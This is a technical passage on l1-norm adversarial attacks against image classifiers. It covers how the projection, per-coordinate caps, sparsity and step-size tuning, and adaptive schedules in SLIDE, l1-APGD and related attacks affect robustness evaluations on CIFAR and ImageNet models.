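Clipping also hurt Square Attack, which uses no gradients. This attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. Its l2 and l-infinity versions place each candidate on the surface of the ball and then clip it to the box. Croce and Hein found that this performed poorly for l1, so they tripled the size of the candidate perturbation and projected it exactly. The projection undoes the tripling unevenly, because the largest changes can remain at the edge of the box while soft thresholding removes the smallest ones. This makes the candidate sparser. They report that the new procedure made the attack more effective.

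Someone running an attack can look for the problem by recording the l1 norm of the final perturbation for each image on which the attack failed. If many of these norms are well below the budget, the projection is the first thing to check. A correct attack can also leave budget unused, because the loss can have a local maximum inside the ball, and a poor search can still use the full budget.

### Capping the change to each coordinate

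The exact projection can also easily include a limit on each coordinate. If no coordinate may change by more than a cap c, each coordinate's room becomes the smaller of c and its distance to the edge of the box, and the rest of the formula stays the same. Shirian and colleagues used this projection for the capped attacks in their October 2026 preprint.

They ran three attacks on six ordinarily trained classifiers, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, which gives 18 settings. The attacks were l1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The caps ran from 64/255 down to 2/255, halving each time. At the CIFAR budget of 4, an attacker must change at least 32 coordinates to use the whole budget under a cap of 32/255, and at least 510 under a cap of 2/255.

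For each setting, they recorded the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success. The table lists these caps in units of 1/255. It includes four adversarially trained classifiers, on which they ran only l1-APGD and SLIDE.

| Classifier | l1-APGD | SLIDE | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8 | 32 | 8 |
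| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l1 | 32 | 64 | not run |
| CIFAR-10, trained against three norms | 64 | 64 | not run |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l-infinity | no cap | 64 | not run |
| ImageNet, trained against l-infinity | no cap | 4 | not run |

The 97% median retention at the caps in the first six rows is less informative than it looks, because the selection rule already excludes anything below 95%. It is more informative that no setting in those rows needed a cap looser than 32/255, though this depends somewhat on the 95% threshold. When Shirian and colleagues required 99%, the median cap rose from 8/255 to 32/255, and five settings needed 64/255. Doubling the budget allowed a tighter cap in 10 of the 18 settings and never required a looser one.

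The attacks kept this success only because the projection enforced the cap during the search. In a control on 4,750 CIFAR-10 images, Shirian and colleagues took finished uncapped perturbations and clipped every change to 16/255. l1-APGD then succeeded on 46.7% of images, compared with about 92% when it ran under the same cap from the start. FMN succeeded on 3.8%, 88 percentage points below its capped search. FMN probably loses more success because it looks for the smallest perturbation that works. Its results lie barely past the point where the label changes, so almost any reduction restores the correct label.

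These losses are much larger than any Croce and Hein found when they replaced the shortcut in SLIDE, but the two comparisons measure different mistakes. The shortcut clips after every step, so the attack computes a new gradient at the clipped image and can use the lost budget elsewhere. If clipping happens only after the last step, the attack can't make this correction. The 88-point loss is therefore a reason not to repair a perturbation after the attack has finished, for example to make it fit a constraint that the attack ignored, but it is not an estimate of the loss from using the shortcut during a run.

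### When a tighter cap raises the success rate

Even with a cap of 4/255, l1-APGD succeeded on 67.25% of 800 images against the ImageNet classifier ViT-B/16, compared with 63.5% without a cap. Any perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped run missed adversarial examples for at least 30 of these images.

The percentage of success retained, 105.9% in this case, therefore reflects the weakness of the uncapped run as much as the effect of the cap. Relative to the 78.75% success rate that l1-APGD reached at 32/255, the run with a cap of 4/255 retained only 85%.

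Shirian and colleagues attribute such reversals to limited computation. They tested this explanation on 700 ImageNet images with a different classifier, ResNet-50, running l1-APGD up to five times per image and keeping the perturbation with the highest loss.

| Runs per image | Success without a cap | Success with a cap of 64/255 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.71% | 92.71% | 4.00 points |
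| 2 | 91.14% | 93.71% | 2.57 points |
| 5 | 92.43% | 94.43% | 2.00 points |

More runs halved the difference, as one would expect if the uncapped search had missed solutions, but did not remove it. After five runs, the capped attack alone had succeeded on 18 images and the uncapped attack alone on four. FMN with 500 iterations showed the same pattern, at 95.0% with the cap and 90.3% without. The cap may help by keeping the attack from committing its budget early to a few large changes, but the experiment did not test that.

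An evaluator can therefore easily check the uncapped attack by adding the successes of a capped run to those of the uncapped run. If robust accuracy falls noticeably, the uncapped attack needs more work.

### Adversarially trained classifiers and the limits of the study

The last four rows of the caps table are less regular. Against Croce and Hein's classifier, trained on l1 perturbations, l1-APGD still worked with a cap of 32/255. Against Maini and colleagues' classifier, trained on three norms, both attacks needed 64/255. No cap worked for l1-APGD against the two l-infinity-trained classifiers, possibly because their training makes small changes spread over many coordinates less effective, so the attacker has to rely on large ones. Shirian and colleagues did not test this explanation.

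SLIDE's ImageNet results seem to contradict this, but they may only reflect how few images it broke. Against the l-infinity-trained classifier, SLIDE broke 6% of the 731 images (about 44) without a cap, and its success rate did not fall at a cap of 4/255. Without a cap, l1-APGD broke 21%. An attack that finds only the easiest adversarial examples can seem unaffected by a constraint that would reduce a stronger attack's success.

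The uncapped SLIDE runs kept the original projection while the capped runs used the exact one, so the SLIDE results reflect the change in projection as well as the cap. Since the exact projection slightly improves SLIDE, the uncapped reference may be a little too weak, which would make the retained success a little too high.

All three attacks ran for 100 iterations, and l1-APGD and SLIDE had only one run per image. Further checks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 support the main result. On 1,000 images, uncapped l1-APGD succeeded on 96.2% and the stronger l1-AutoAttack ensemble on 98.5%, so the reference was close to the best available. With five runs, l1-APGD succeeded more often both with and without the cap, and it still retained 95.8%. Shirian and colleagues report no comparable check for ViT-B/16, where the uncapped search was visibly weak.

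The small budgets limit the conclusions more. At a budget of 4 on CIFAR-10, a third of what Croce and Hein used, l1-APGD broke fewer than 9% of the images that the l1-trained classifier had labelled correctly, so its row in the table describes the most vulnerable images, not typical ones. For ordinarily trained classifiers, caps stayed the same or tightened as the budget grew, but only up to 4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet.

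## Setting the sparsity and step size by hand

SLIDE's user sets the number of selected coordinates, k, and the step size, γ, separately. Each selected coordinate moves by γ/k, and the projection then shrinks these movements by an amount that also depends on k. Tuning k with γ fixed therefore changes both how many coordinates are selected and how far each one moves.

### How far each coordinate moves

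Tramèr and Boneh originally used a step size of 2 at a budget of 2000/255. Croce and Hein scaled this in proportion to their CIFAR-10 budget of 12, which gave γ = 3.06. The table shows how far each selected coordinate moves in one step of this length.

| k | k/d | Movement per coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 31 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 307 | 10% | 0.01 |

At k = 3, the step would move each selected coordinate by the full range from black to white, so nearly all of them hit the edge of the box. If coordinates have room to change by 0.5 on average, clipping to the box removes half of the step. At k = 307, a coordinate must be selected ten times to move by 0.1, even if the projection removes nothing.

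Adjusting γ only partly solves these problems. With k = 3, a step of 0.3 would move each coordinate by a moderate 0.1, but the attack would need 40 iterations to use a budget of 12, compared with about four at γ = 3.06. With k = 307, moving each coordinate by 0.1 would take a step of 30.7, more than twice the budget.

The ratio γ/k, which is the movement per coordinate, is often easier to compare between attacks than either number alone. Maini and colleagues use a very different k and step size from SLIDE's defaults, but they move each coordinate by 0.05 to 0.2, a range that includes SLIDE's 0.1. If an attacker draws k at random and keeps γ fixed, the movement per coordinate varies too, by up to a factor of 40 over the range of percentiles that Tramèr and Boneh used in training.

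### How much of a new change survives the projection

Suppose m coordinates, each changed by ε/m, already use the whole budget. The next step adds a change of γ/k to each of k other coordinates. The total is now ε + γ, so the projection has to remove γ. If the box does not interfere and no change falls to zero, the projection removes the same amount, γ/(m + k), from all m + k changes. What remains of each new change is

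γ/k − γ/(m + k) = (γ/k) · m/(m + k).

The projection therefore keeps a fraction m/(m + k) of each new change, whatever the value of γ. This assumes that no change falls to zero, which is always true if γ is at most ε, because the projection then removes less than ε/m from each change.

The table applies this formula to m = 120, ε = 12 and γ = 3.06, so each existing change is 0.1. The numbers are calculated for an idealised case, not measured in an attack.

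| k | New change before projection | Fraction that survives | New change after projection | Budget moved to new coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.099 | 79% | 0.078 | 2.4 |
| 92 | 0.033 | 57% | 0.019 | 1.7 |
| 307 | 0.010 | 28% | 0.003 | 0.9 |

Raising k from 31 to 307 makes each new change ten times smaller before the projection and 28 times smaller after it. If the next step selects 307 different coordinates, the projection removes at least 0.004 from every change, which erases a change of 0.003.

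A longer step does not solve this. With k = 307 and γ = 30.7, each new change starts at 0.1, the same size as the existing ones. The projection then shrinks each of the 427 changes by 0.072, to 0.028. The new coordinates gain more than they did with the shorter step, but the existing ones lose almost three quarters of their change in a single iteration.

The formula shows why k, γ and the projection have to be considered together, but it cannot predict the best k because, in a real run, the existing changes differ in size, the box constraint stops some coordinates from moving further, and many selected coordinates have already changed.

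### Robust accuracy at five values of k

To measure the effect of k, Croce and Hein ran SLIDE once for each of five values of k on each of 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers, with 100 iterations, a budget of 12 and 1,000 test images. The default k of 1% gave the lowest robust accuracy on eight classifiers, 3% on three and 0.1% on one.

The table shows four of the classifiers. Croce and Hein trained the first against l1 perturbations, Augustin and colleagues the second against l2, and Carmon and colleagues the third against l-infinity. The fourth, by Xiao and colleagues, is known for severe gradient masking. Each entry is a robust accuracy in percent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

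| Classifier | k = 3 (0.1%) | k = 9 (0.3%) | k = 31 (1%) | k = 92 (3%) | k = 307 (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against l1 | 74.5 | 70.1 | 66.6 | 64.4 | 65.7 |
| Trained against l2 | 60.9 | 53.0 | 48.8 | 59.3 | 74.1 |
| Trained against l-infinity | 41.4 | 29.9 | 19.7 | 24.2 | 64.4 |
| Gradient masking | 28.2 | 30.1 | 33.3 | 36.1 | 45.4 |

A poorly chosen k can make a weak classifier look strong. At k = 31, the l-infinity-trained classifier is 47 percentage points less robust than the l1-trained one. At k = 307, the difference is about one point, and the l2-trained classifier appears to be the most robust of all 12. Using k = 307 for every model would therefore rank them wrongly, even though the setting is the same for each.

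The default k did much less harm, raising the measured robust accuracy by only 1.5 to 2.2 points on the three classifiers where 3% was best. Croce and Hein also ran SLIDE ten times per image at the default k, but the ten runs together did no better than a single run at 3%. On the l1-trained classifier, the ten runs gave 65.9% and the single run gave 64.4%. On the other two classifiers, the single run did as well or slightly better.

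All three of these classifiers were trained on l1 perturbations, alone or alongside other kinds. On a fourth classifier trained this way, 1% worked better than 3% by 0.9 points. On the three l2-trained classifiers, moving from 1% to 3% weakened the attack by 10 to 13 points. Training on l1 perturbations may make a classifier more resistant to the sparse changes it saw during training, so an attacker does better by spreading the changes more widely. The experiment did not test this explanation, and four classifiers are too few to establish a rule.

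Croce and Hein varied only k and do not report adjusting γ to match. The k = 3 column therefore shows the effect of moving three coordinates by 1.0 each, which is a poor combination for the reasons above. Their version of SLIDE followed the original code, including the clipping shortcut, which wastes the most budget when k is small. With a shorter step and the exact projection, small values of k might do better than they do in the table.

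The comparison with l1-APGD has the same limitation. l1-APGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of the five SLIDE settings on 11 of the 12 classifiers, so tuning k alone was not enough to match it. The comparison does not show how close SLIDE would come with both k and γ tuned.

### Moving to another dataset or budget

For ImageNet, Croce and Hein retuned SLIDE and chose k/d = 0.1%, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 default. They attributed the smaller value to ImageNet's larger number of coordinates. A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels and three color channels, which gives 150,528 coordinates, so 0.1% is about 151 of them.

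Relative to the budget, the counts are more consistent than the percentages. On ImageNet, 151 coordinates at a budget of 60 is 2.5 per unit of budget. On CIFAR-10, 31 coordinates at a budget of 12 is 2.6 per unit. This roughly agrees with Croce and Hein's calculation of the steepest step inside the box, which changes about two coordinates per unit of budget regardless of image size. A k of about 2.5 times the budget is therefore a sensible starting point for a new dataset, but a search is still needed because the rule comes from only two settings.

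Shirian and colleagues kept SLIDE's released settings on both datasets, with sparsity set at the 99th percentile and a step size of 0.255 times the budget. This suited their comparison of capped and uncapped attacks, but the same settings produce very different steps on the two datasets.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 4 | 20 |
| k | 31 | 1,505 |
| Step size | 1.02 | 5.1 |
| Movement per coordinate | 0.033 | 0.0034 |
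| Largest possible movement in 100 iterations | 1 (the full range) | 0.34 |

On ImageNet, SLIDE moved each selected coordinate by less than 1/255 per iteration, the smallest difference between two colour values in an ordinary image file. Even a coordinate selected in all 100 iterations could move only 0.34 from its starting value.

The resulting perturbations reflect this. On an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, the median largest change was 0.28 for SLIDE and 0.31 for l1-APGD, and both attacks had an effective support of about 38 coordinates. On an undefended ImageNet classifier, SLIDE's median largest change was only 0.15, compared with 0.46 for l1-APGD, and its effective support was 502 coordinates instead of 215. (All these figures come from uncapped runs whose budgets Shirian and colleagues had matched to the l1 norms of successful capped runs.)

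This wide spread did SLIDE little visible harm on undefended ImageNet classifiers. It succeeded on 86% of images against one of them, compared with 89% for l1-APGD, and on 71% against the other, compared with 64% for l1-APGD. But against the l-infinity-trained ImageNet classifier, SLIDE succeeded on far fewer images than l1-APGD. If that classifier is vulnerable mainly to large changes, a k of 1,505 would explain both this gap and why a cap of 4/255 did not lower SLIDE's success rate. Shirian and colleagues did not try other values of k, so this is a conjecture.

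It would be a mistake, then, to tune on an undefended model and reuse the settings on a defended one.

### A tuning procedure

The search should cover k and γ together. One way is to space the values of k evenly on a logarithmic scale, as Croce and Hein did, and try several sizes of movement per coordinate for each k. The table gives the step sizes for a budget of 12 and 100 iterations.

| k | Each coordinate moves 0.03 | Each coordinate moves 0.1 | Each coordinate moves 0.3 |
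|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | omit | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 31 | 0.93 | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| 92 | 2.8 | 9.2 | omit |
| 307 | 9.2 | omit | omit |

The grid has 11 settings. It omits three combinations because the step would be longer than the whole budget, and the one at the top left because 100 steps of 0.09 add up to only 9, so the attack could never use the full budget of 12.

Testing all of them on 200 images takes 220,000 gradient computations, slightly more than two ordinary runs on 1,000 images take. At the speed Croce and Hein report for SLIDE on a small CIFAR-10 network, this takes about a minute. Every run should use the exact projection, because the clipping shortcut would put settings with large movements at a disadvantage.

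The 200 images should be separate from those in the final evaluation. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026), which does not study l1 attacks, chooses all settings on a separate part of the data and tunes the step size independently for each of the two versions of PGD it compares. When two attacks share a step size, one can appear better only because that step size suits it.

Two other features of that paper's procedure would suit SLIDE less well. It tunes in three phases, fixing the best settings from each before starting the next. With SLIDE, the best k at γ = 3.06 may not be the best k at another step size, so fixing k first could miss the best pair. The paper also selects settings by the number of successful attacks per unit of time, which favours fast settings. An evaluator who wants the tightest upper bound would instead select the settings with the lowest robust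 accuracy at a fixed number of iterations.

Tuning on the evaluation images can distort comparisons between attacks, although the upper bound would still be valid. If an evaluator picks the best of 11 settings on the test images for one attack but uses the default settings for another, the first attack has had 11 times as many chances to succeed.

With only 200 images, the search can rule out bad settings but can't reliably separate good ones, because a difference of two percentage points is just four images. It is therefore better to keep the best three or four settings, run each on all the evaluation images, and count an image as broken if any run breaks it. The combined robust accuracy is never higher than the lowest from a single run, and it is lower if another run breaks an image that the strongest run missed. The extra runs add gradient computations, so a fair comparison should give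 other attacks the same total.

### Signs of a poor setting

If the loss levels off early, the step may be too long. Croce and Hein found that, over 100 iterations, the loss for SLIDE and the attack of Maini and colleagues tended to level off quickly, at a lower value than l1-APGD eventually reached. In the idealised example with k = 31, every iteration moves 2.4 of the 12 units of budget, a fifth of the perturbation, to new coordinates, so the attack cannot settle. The loss then tends to jump up and down between iterations. A simple check is to continue from the point with the highest loss using half the step size. If the loss rises again, the original step was too long.

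A smooth, flat loss curve is harder to interpret because the attack may have reached a local maximum, or each coordinate may be moving too little to matter. Trying a smaller k with the same γ helps to tell which, because each selected coordinate then moves farther.

If an attack leaves part of its budget unused, the settings may be the cause, as well as the projection. When k is small and the step is long, the box constraint is probably responsible. An attack with a very short step may run out of iterations before it uses the whole budget. The step size γ times the number of iterations must be at least ε, and preferably several times larger, because the projection keeps removing part of what the attack adds.

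When robust accuracy changes sharply with k, the search needs a finer grid. On the l2-trained classifier in the table of accuracies, robust accuracy falls from 53.0% at k = 9 to 48.8% at k = 31, then rises to 59.3% at k = 92, so the best k could easily lie between two of these values. On the l1-trained classifier, it changes by only 1.3 points between k = 92 and k = 307, so a finer search in that range would probably gain little.

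If the best result is at the edge of the grid, the search should continue beyond it. Sometimes, though, tuning k is not enough. On the classifier with gradient masking, robust accuracy kept falling as k shrank and reached 28.2% at k = 3, but Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.2%.

Shirian and colleagues also record each perturbation's largest single change and effective support, which can reveal a poor setting that may not be apparent from the success rate. The largest change is most useful when compared with the farthest a coordinate could have moved, which is γ/k times the number of iterations. If many perturbations come close to that limit, the settings are restricting the attack more than the l1 budget is, and the attacker should lower k or raise γ.

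## Letting the attack adapt its own settings

SLIDE uses one k and one step size for every image and every iteration, so an evaluator has to search for good settings again for each classifier. l1-APGD keeps the top-k step but changes k and the step size during the run, separately for each image. Croce and Hein wanted an attack that searches widely at first and refines a good perturbation later, with both stages fitting within the user's iteration limit.

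### The rules of a run

The basic version works as follows, for a budget ε and N iterations:

1. Set k to 20% of all coordinates and the step size η to ε. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 12, k is 614 and η is 12.
2. At each iteration, move the k coordinates with the largest gradient magnitudes by η/k each, then apply the exact projection. Keep a copy of the best point, the image with the highest loss so far.
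3. Hold a checkpoint every 4% of N iterations, rounded up. Count the coordinates that the best point changes and divide by 1.5 to get the new k.
4. If the new k is at least 95% of the old one, divide η by 1.5, but never go below ε/10.
5. Otherwise, reset η to ε and continue from the best point.

The attack starts with a large k for speed. Its first steps move 614 coordinates by about 0.02 each, whereas the steepest step inside the box would change only about 24 coordinates.

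Dividing by 1.5 makes each step sparser than the perturbation it acts on, which concentrates the perturbation. Suppose the best point changes m coordinates by ε/m each, and the next step pushes two thirds of them further in the same direction. With η = ε, each selected coordinate gains 1.5ε/m, and the total rises to 2ε. If the box constraint is inactive, the projection then reduces every change by ε/m. The unselected third return to their original values, and the selected coordinates use the whole budget. With η = ε/10, the same transfer would take ten steps.

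Croce and Hein reason that as long as k keeps falling, each sparser step can reach parts of the allowed set that denser steps could not, so the attack should take long steps. They don't say why the run returns to its best point at a reset, but a step as long as the whole budget can undo a lot of progress, so it makes sense to start from there. They assume that once k stops falling, the perturbation is close to its final form and the steps are too long to improve it.

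The table shows one checkpoint on CIFAR-10, with invented numbers. At the previous checkpoint, the best point had 300 changed coordinates, which gave k = 200, and η is now 8.

| | Best point now changes 240 coordinates | Best point now changes 291 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| New k | 160 | 194 |
| New k / old k | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| New step size | 12 (reset) | 5.33 (8 divided by 1.5) |
| Movement per coordinate | 0.075 | 0.027 |
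| Next step starts from | the best point | the current point |

The loss affects k and the step size only by determining the best point. If the loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, the best point is unchanged, so k stays the same and the step shrinks. If a new best point changes more coordinates than the old one, k rises and the step also shrinks. The rule does not force k down to a particular value, but Croce and Hein found that it averaged around 2ε towards the end of a run, as their theory of the steepest step predicts. The average varied between classifiers.

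The interval between checkpoints is a fixed share of the run, so it grows with the number of iterations, N. If the best point always changed exactly k coordinates, k would fall from 614 to 24 in eight checkpoints. Eight checkpoints take 32 iterations in a 100-iteration run and eight in a 25-iteration run, which has a checkpoint after every iteration.

### Searching a larger ball first

Croce and Hein also designed a three-phase version, which they used for all their main comparisons. It runs the first 30% of the iterations in a ball of radius 3ε, the next 30% in one of radius 2ε and the last 40% in the ball of radius ε, always staying inside the box. With ε = 12, a 100-iteration run has 30 iterations at radius 36, 30 at 24 and 40 at 12. Each new phase starts from the previous result, projected onto the smaller set.

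With three coordinates, the l1 ball is an octahedron. One coordinate uses the whole budget at each corner, and two share it along each edge. With 3,072 coordinates, a perturbation that spends the whole budget on 40 of them lies on a 39-dimensional face. To get there from a denser perturbation, the attack has to return the other 3,032 coordinates exactly to their original values. Once the budget is spent, it also cannot enlarge one change without shrinking others. Croce and Hein expect the highest losses to lie on such low-dimensional faces, which is plausible but unproven.

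The same perturbation lies well inside a ball of radius 36. The attack can enlarge, shrink or add changes, and the projection doesn't reduce them until their l1 norm exceeds 36, though the box still limits each coordinate.

The later projections help remove the weaker changes. Suppose the first phase ends with 40 changes of 0.6 and 80 of 0.15, which add up to 36. Projecting onto the ball of radius 24 subtracts 0.1 from each, leaving 40 changes of 0.5 and 80 of 0.05. If the second phase altered nothing, projecting onto the ball of radius 12 would erase the 80 small changes and leave 40 changes of 0.3. In a real run, the attack has 30 iterations between these projections to correct the selection.

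However, images from the first 60% of the run exceed the budget, so they do not count as successes. If the larger balls lead the attack to a poor region, it has only the remaining 40% of the run to find a better one.

### What the loss curves show

Croce and Hein plotted the highest average loss so far and the robust accuracy at each iteration for the runs that compared the two projections. These runs attacked two classifiers, their own l1-trained one and an l2-trained one by Rice and colleagues. The basic version of l1-APGD reached a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy than SLIDE or the attack of Maini and colleagues, and the three-phase version did better still. The larger balls gave the three-phase version a good enough start to overtake the other attacks within a few iterations of entering the final ball.

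They then ran the basic version with 10, 25, 50 and 100 iterations. In longer runs, the loss rose more slowly at first because the checkpoints were further apart, but it ended higher. On both classifiers, l1-APGD with only 25 iterations reached a higher loss and lower robust accuracy than both older attacks did with 100.

That fourfold saving is measured against untuned competitors. On the l1-trained classifier, SLIDE does better at k = 92 than at its default of 31, but the curves do not include k = 92. This objection is weaker for the l2-trained classifier, where the default k was the best of the five that Croce and Hein tried. On that classifier, robust accuracy after 100 iterations was 32.3% under SLIDE and 27.1% under three-phase l1-APGD.

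l1-APGD also outperformed SLIDE at a larger budget. On the four most robust classifiers, it reduced robust accuracy to 1.4 to 5.3 percentage points below SLIDE's at a budget of 12 and 2.1 to 8.5 points below at 16, and the gap widened on all four. Croce and Hein do not say whether they lengthened SLIDE's step to match the larger budget, so too short a step may explain part of the widening.

The curves only partly separate the effect of the projection from that of the adaptation. The exact projection helped SLIDE very little, so the remaining gap to l1-APGD must come from something else, most likely the adaptive settings. But l1-APGD was much weaker with the clipping shortcut, probably because its long steps often take coordinates out of the box. The benefit of the adaptation therefore depends on the projection, and the two effects cannot simply be added.

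Apart from the three phases, the curves also combine the effects of all parts of the adaptation, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from changing k, shrinking the step or returning to the best point. A version of SLIDE with a fixed k and a shrinking step would be a useful control, because SLIDE's constant step is a likely cause of its early plateau.

### How far the fixed constants carry over

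Croce and Hein call l1-APGD parameter-free, meaning that the user has nothing to tune. The attack still contains about ten constants, including the initial 20%, the two divisors of 1.5, the 95% threshold, the smallest step size, and the lengths and radii of the phases. Croce and Hein report no experiments that vary these constants.

The constants carried over well in Croce and Hein's own tests. They used the same values on 12 classifiers for CIFAR-10, two for CIFAR-100 and two for ImageNet. For ImageNet they retuned SLIDE's k but left l1-APGD's settings unchanged, and l1-APGD still gave lower robust accuracy than SLIDE: 43.6% versus 44.7% on an l2-trained classifier, and 6.3% versus 11.5% on an l-infinity-trained one.

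The exception was the CIFAR-10 classifier with gradient masking, which l1-APGD left at 41.4% accuracy. SLIDE did better at four of the five values of k. l1-APGD may be badly suited to this model because it starts by moving 20% of the coordinates, while the sparsest steps work best here. Croce and Hein also lowered this starting fraction to 5% themselves when they used l1-APGD for adversarial training.

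All of these classifiers were convolutional networks. Shirian and colleagues have since run the attack on a transformer, ViT-B/16, and on five undefended convolutional networks. The table gives the percentage of correctly labelled images that each attack caused the network to mislabel in 100 iterations without a cap, at a budget of 4 for the CIFAR datasets and 20 for ImageNet.

| Classifier | l1-APGD | SLIDE | FMN |
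|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 96.0 | 90.8 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 96.9 | 89.3 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 97.5 | 93.3 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 97.4 | 91.4 | 92.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 89.0 | 86.3 | 89.7 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 63.5 | 71.1 | 76.0 |

l1-APGD beat SLIDE on all five convolutional networks, by 2.7 to 7.6 points, but on the transformer it was the weakest of the three. The schedule may not be to blame. SLIDE also used a different loss in these runs, based on the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival, and a different random start. Still, l1-APGD's higher success rate on this model under a cap confirms that its uncapped search was weak.

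The starting fraction of 20% is one constant that could cause trouble on large images, because it makes the initial k grow with the number of coordinates, while the k the attack should end at grows with the budget. On ImageNet, the initial k is about 30,100, so at a budget of 20 the first step moves each of those coordinates by 0.0007, a sixth of one colour level. If k fell by a factor of 1.5 at every checkpoint, the basic version would need 17 checkpoints, or 68 of its 100 iterations, to reach 2ε = 40. The three-phase version should be less affected because its checkpoints are closer together: 4% of a 30- or 40-iteration phase is less than two iterations. Image size alone cannot explain the transformer result, however, because l1-APGD did well on ResNet-50 with images of the same size.

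A user can look for these problems by recording k and η at each checkpoint. If k is still falling quickly when the run ends, the attack has not had time to concentrate the perturbation, and more iterations or a smaller initial k may help. If η falls to its minimum early and stays there while the loss is flat, the attack has settled around one point, and restarting from a different point is more likely to help than running longer.

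### Attacks that change the schedule

Counting changed coordinates also has a weakness, because a change of 0.0001 counts as much as a change of 1. Duhme and colleagues compared l1-APGD with an adaptive Frank-Wolfe attack that uses a norm with p = 1.01, which is almost l1. l1-APGD's perturbations were sparser by their looser measure, which ignores tiny changes, but less sparse by the strict count of changed coordinates on most models, with or without adversarial training. They conclude that sparsity depends on the optimisation method as well as the norm.

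This pattern suggests that l1-APGD often leaves many tiny changes alongside a few large ones. If so, the k it calculates is larger than the number of coordinates that matter, and the tiny changes can keep the number of changed coordinates steady enough to trigger a smaller step. Counting only changes above some threshold would be a simple fix, but it would add another constant.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, July 2026) adapts l1-APGD to search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The adapted attack, APGD_min, keeps the top-k step, the exact projection and the sparsity-based checkpoint rule, but replaces the fixed radii with one that changes for each image. It sets the first radius from a linear estimate of the distance to the nearest wrong label, using the largest gradient magnitude. Whenever it finds an adversarial example, it shrinks the radius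 towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far, and otherwise it expands the radius. These adjustments get smaller during the run. The step size changes in proportion to the radius, and checkpoints halve it, whereas l1-APGD divides it by 1.5.

The three-phase version uses the same radii of 36, 24 and 12 for every image, even if one image needs a perturbation of only size 3 and another needs 11. APGD_min adapts to each image, and one run estimates robust accuracy at every budget.

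Scionis and colleagues tested APGD_min as part of an ensemble. A greedy procedure assigned queries (forward or backward passes) to whichever attack improved the results most per query on 17 classifiers. For l1, APGD_min, run with two losses, received 2,900 queries when the total was 4,000 and 9,000 when it was 12,000. The rest went to FMN and PDPGD, another minimum-norm attack.

They then compared the ensemble with l1-AutoAttack on 13 other classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their score measures how close an attack's curve of robust accuracy against budget comes to the best curve from all the attacks in their pool, where 100% is a perfect match. With 4,000 queries, the ensemble matched or beat l1-AutoAttack on 8 of the 13 classifiers. With 12,000, it matched or beat it on all 13, scoring 0 to 2.05 percentage points higher.

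These margins need some caution. AutoAttack reports robust accuracy at one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and drew straight lines between the results. Where the true curve bends towards the axes, a straight line lies above it and makes AutoAttack look slightly weaker. Also, none of the 13 classifiers was trained on l1 perturbations; 12 were trained on l-infinity perturbations and one on l0. The only classifier in the study trained on l1 alone was among the 17 used to build the ensemble, and on that classifier the ensemble with 12,000 queries tied with l1-AutoAttack at 98.82%.

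The large share of queries that went to APGD_min suggests that it is a strong l1 attack. It is still unclear whether its changing radius is better than three fixed radii, because Scionis and colleagues did not compare it on its own with l1-APGD using the same number of queries.

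## How many iterations and restarts to use

l1-APGD fits its schedule to the number of iterations that the user allows, but the user still has to choose that number. The same is true of the number of runs per image. The right choice depends on how quickly the attack can find good coordinates and on how much its result varies from one starting point to another.

### Why l1 attacks tend to need more iterations

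A sign step moves all 3,072 coordinates at once. If the step size equals the l-infinity budget, one step from the original image can change every coordinate as far as the budget allows. A single-coordinate l1 step changes only one coordinate, which has room to move by 0.5 on average. The attack therefore needs about 25 steps to use up an l1 budget of 12, and more to correct any of its choices of coordinate.

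A single-coordinate l1 attack is also slower to correct mistakes, because it has to replace its bad choices one by one. An l-infinity attack can correct many coordinates at once. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a coordinate takes eight iterations to move from one limit to the other, but a thousand coordinates can do so in the same eight iterations.

Top-k steps use up the budget much faster. With SLIDE's usual CIFAR-10 settings (k = 31 and a step size of 3.06), four steps are enough to use it up. Ten steps add up to 2.6 times the budget, about the same as ten l-infinity steps of 2/255 under a budget of 8/255. But ten SLIDE steps make only 310 coordinate updates, while ten sign steps make 30,720. SLIDE needs the extra iterations to find a good set of coordinates.

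Tramèr and Boneh's adversarial training settings fit this account. On CIFAR-10, they used 10 steps for l-infinity and 20 for l1, because they had found that 10 l1 steps did not give a strong attack. On MNIST, they used 40 steps for l-infinity and 100 for both l1 and l2, so the larger number there was not specific to l1.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* does not follow the same pattern. In training, Maini and colleagues used 50 steps for l1 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used 50 on MNIST and 40 on CIFAR-10 for l-infinity, and 100 on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10 for l2. At test time, they used 100 steps each for l1 and l-infinity on both datasets, and 200 on MNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10 for l2. These counts are weak evidence that l1 needs no extra steps, because the CIFAR-10 model they trained only on their l1 attack failed against other l1 attacks.

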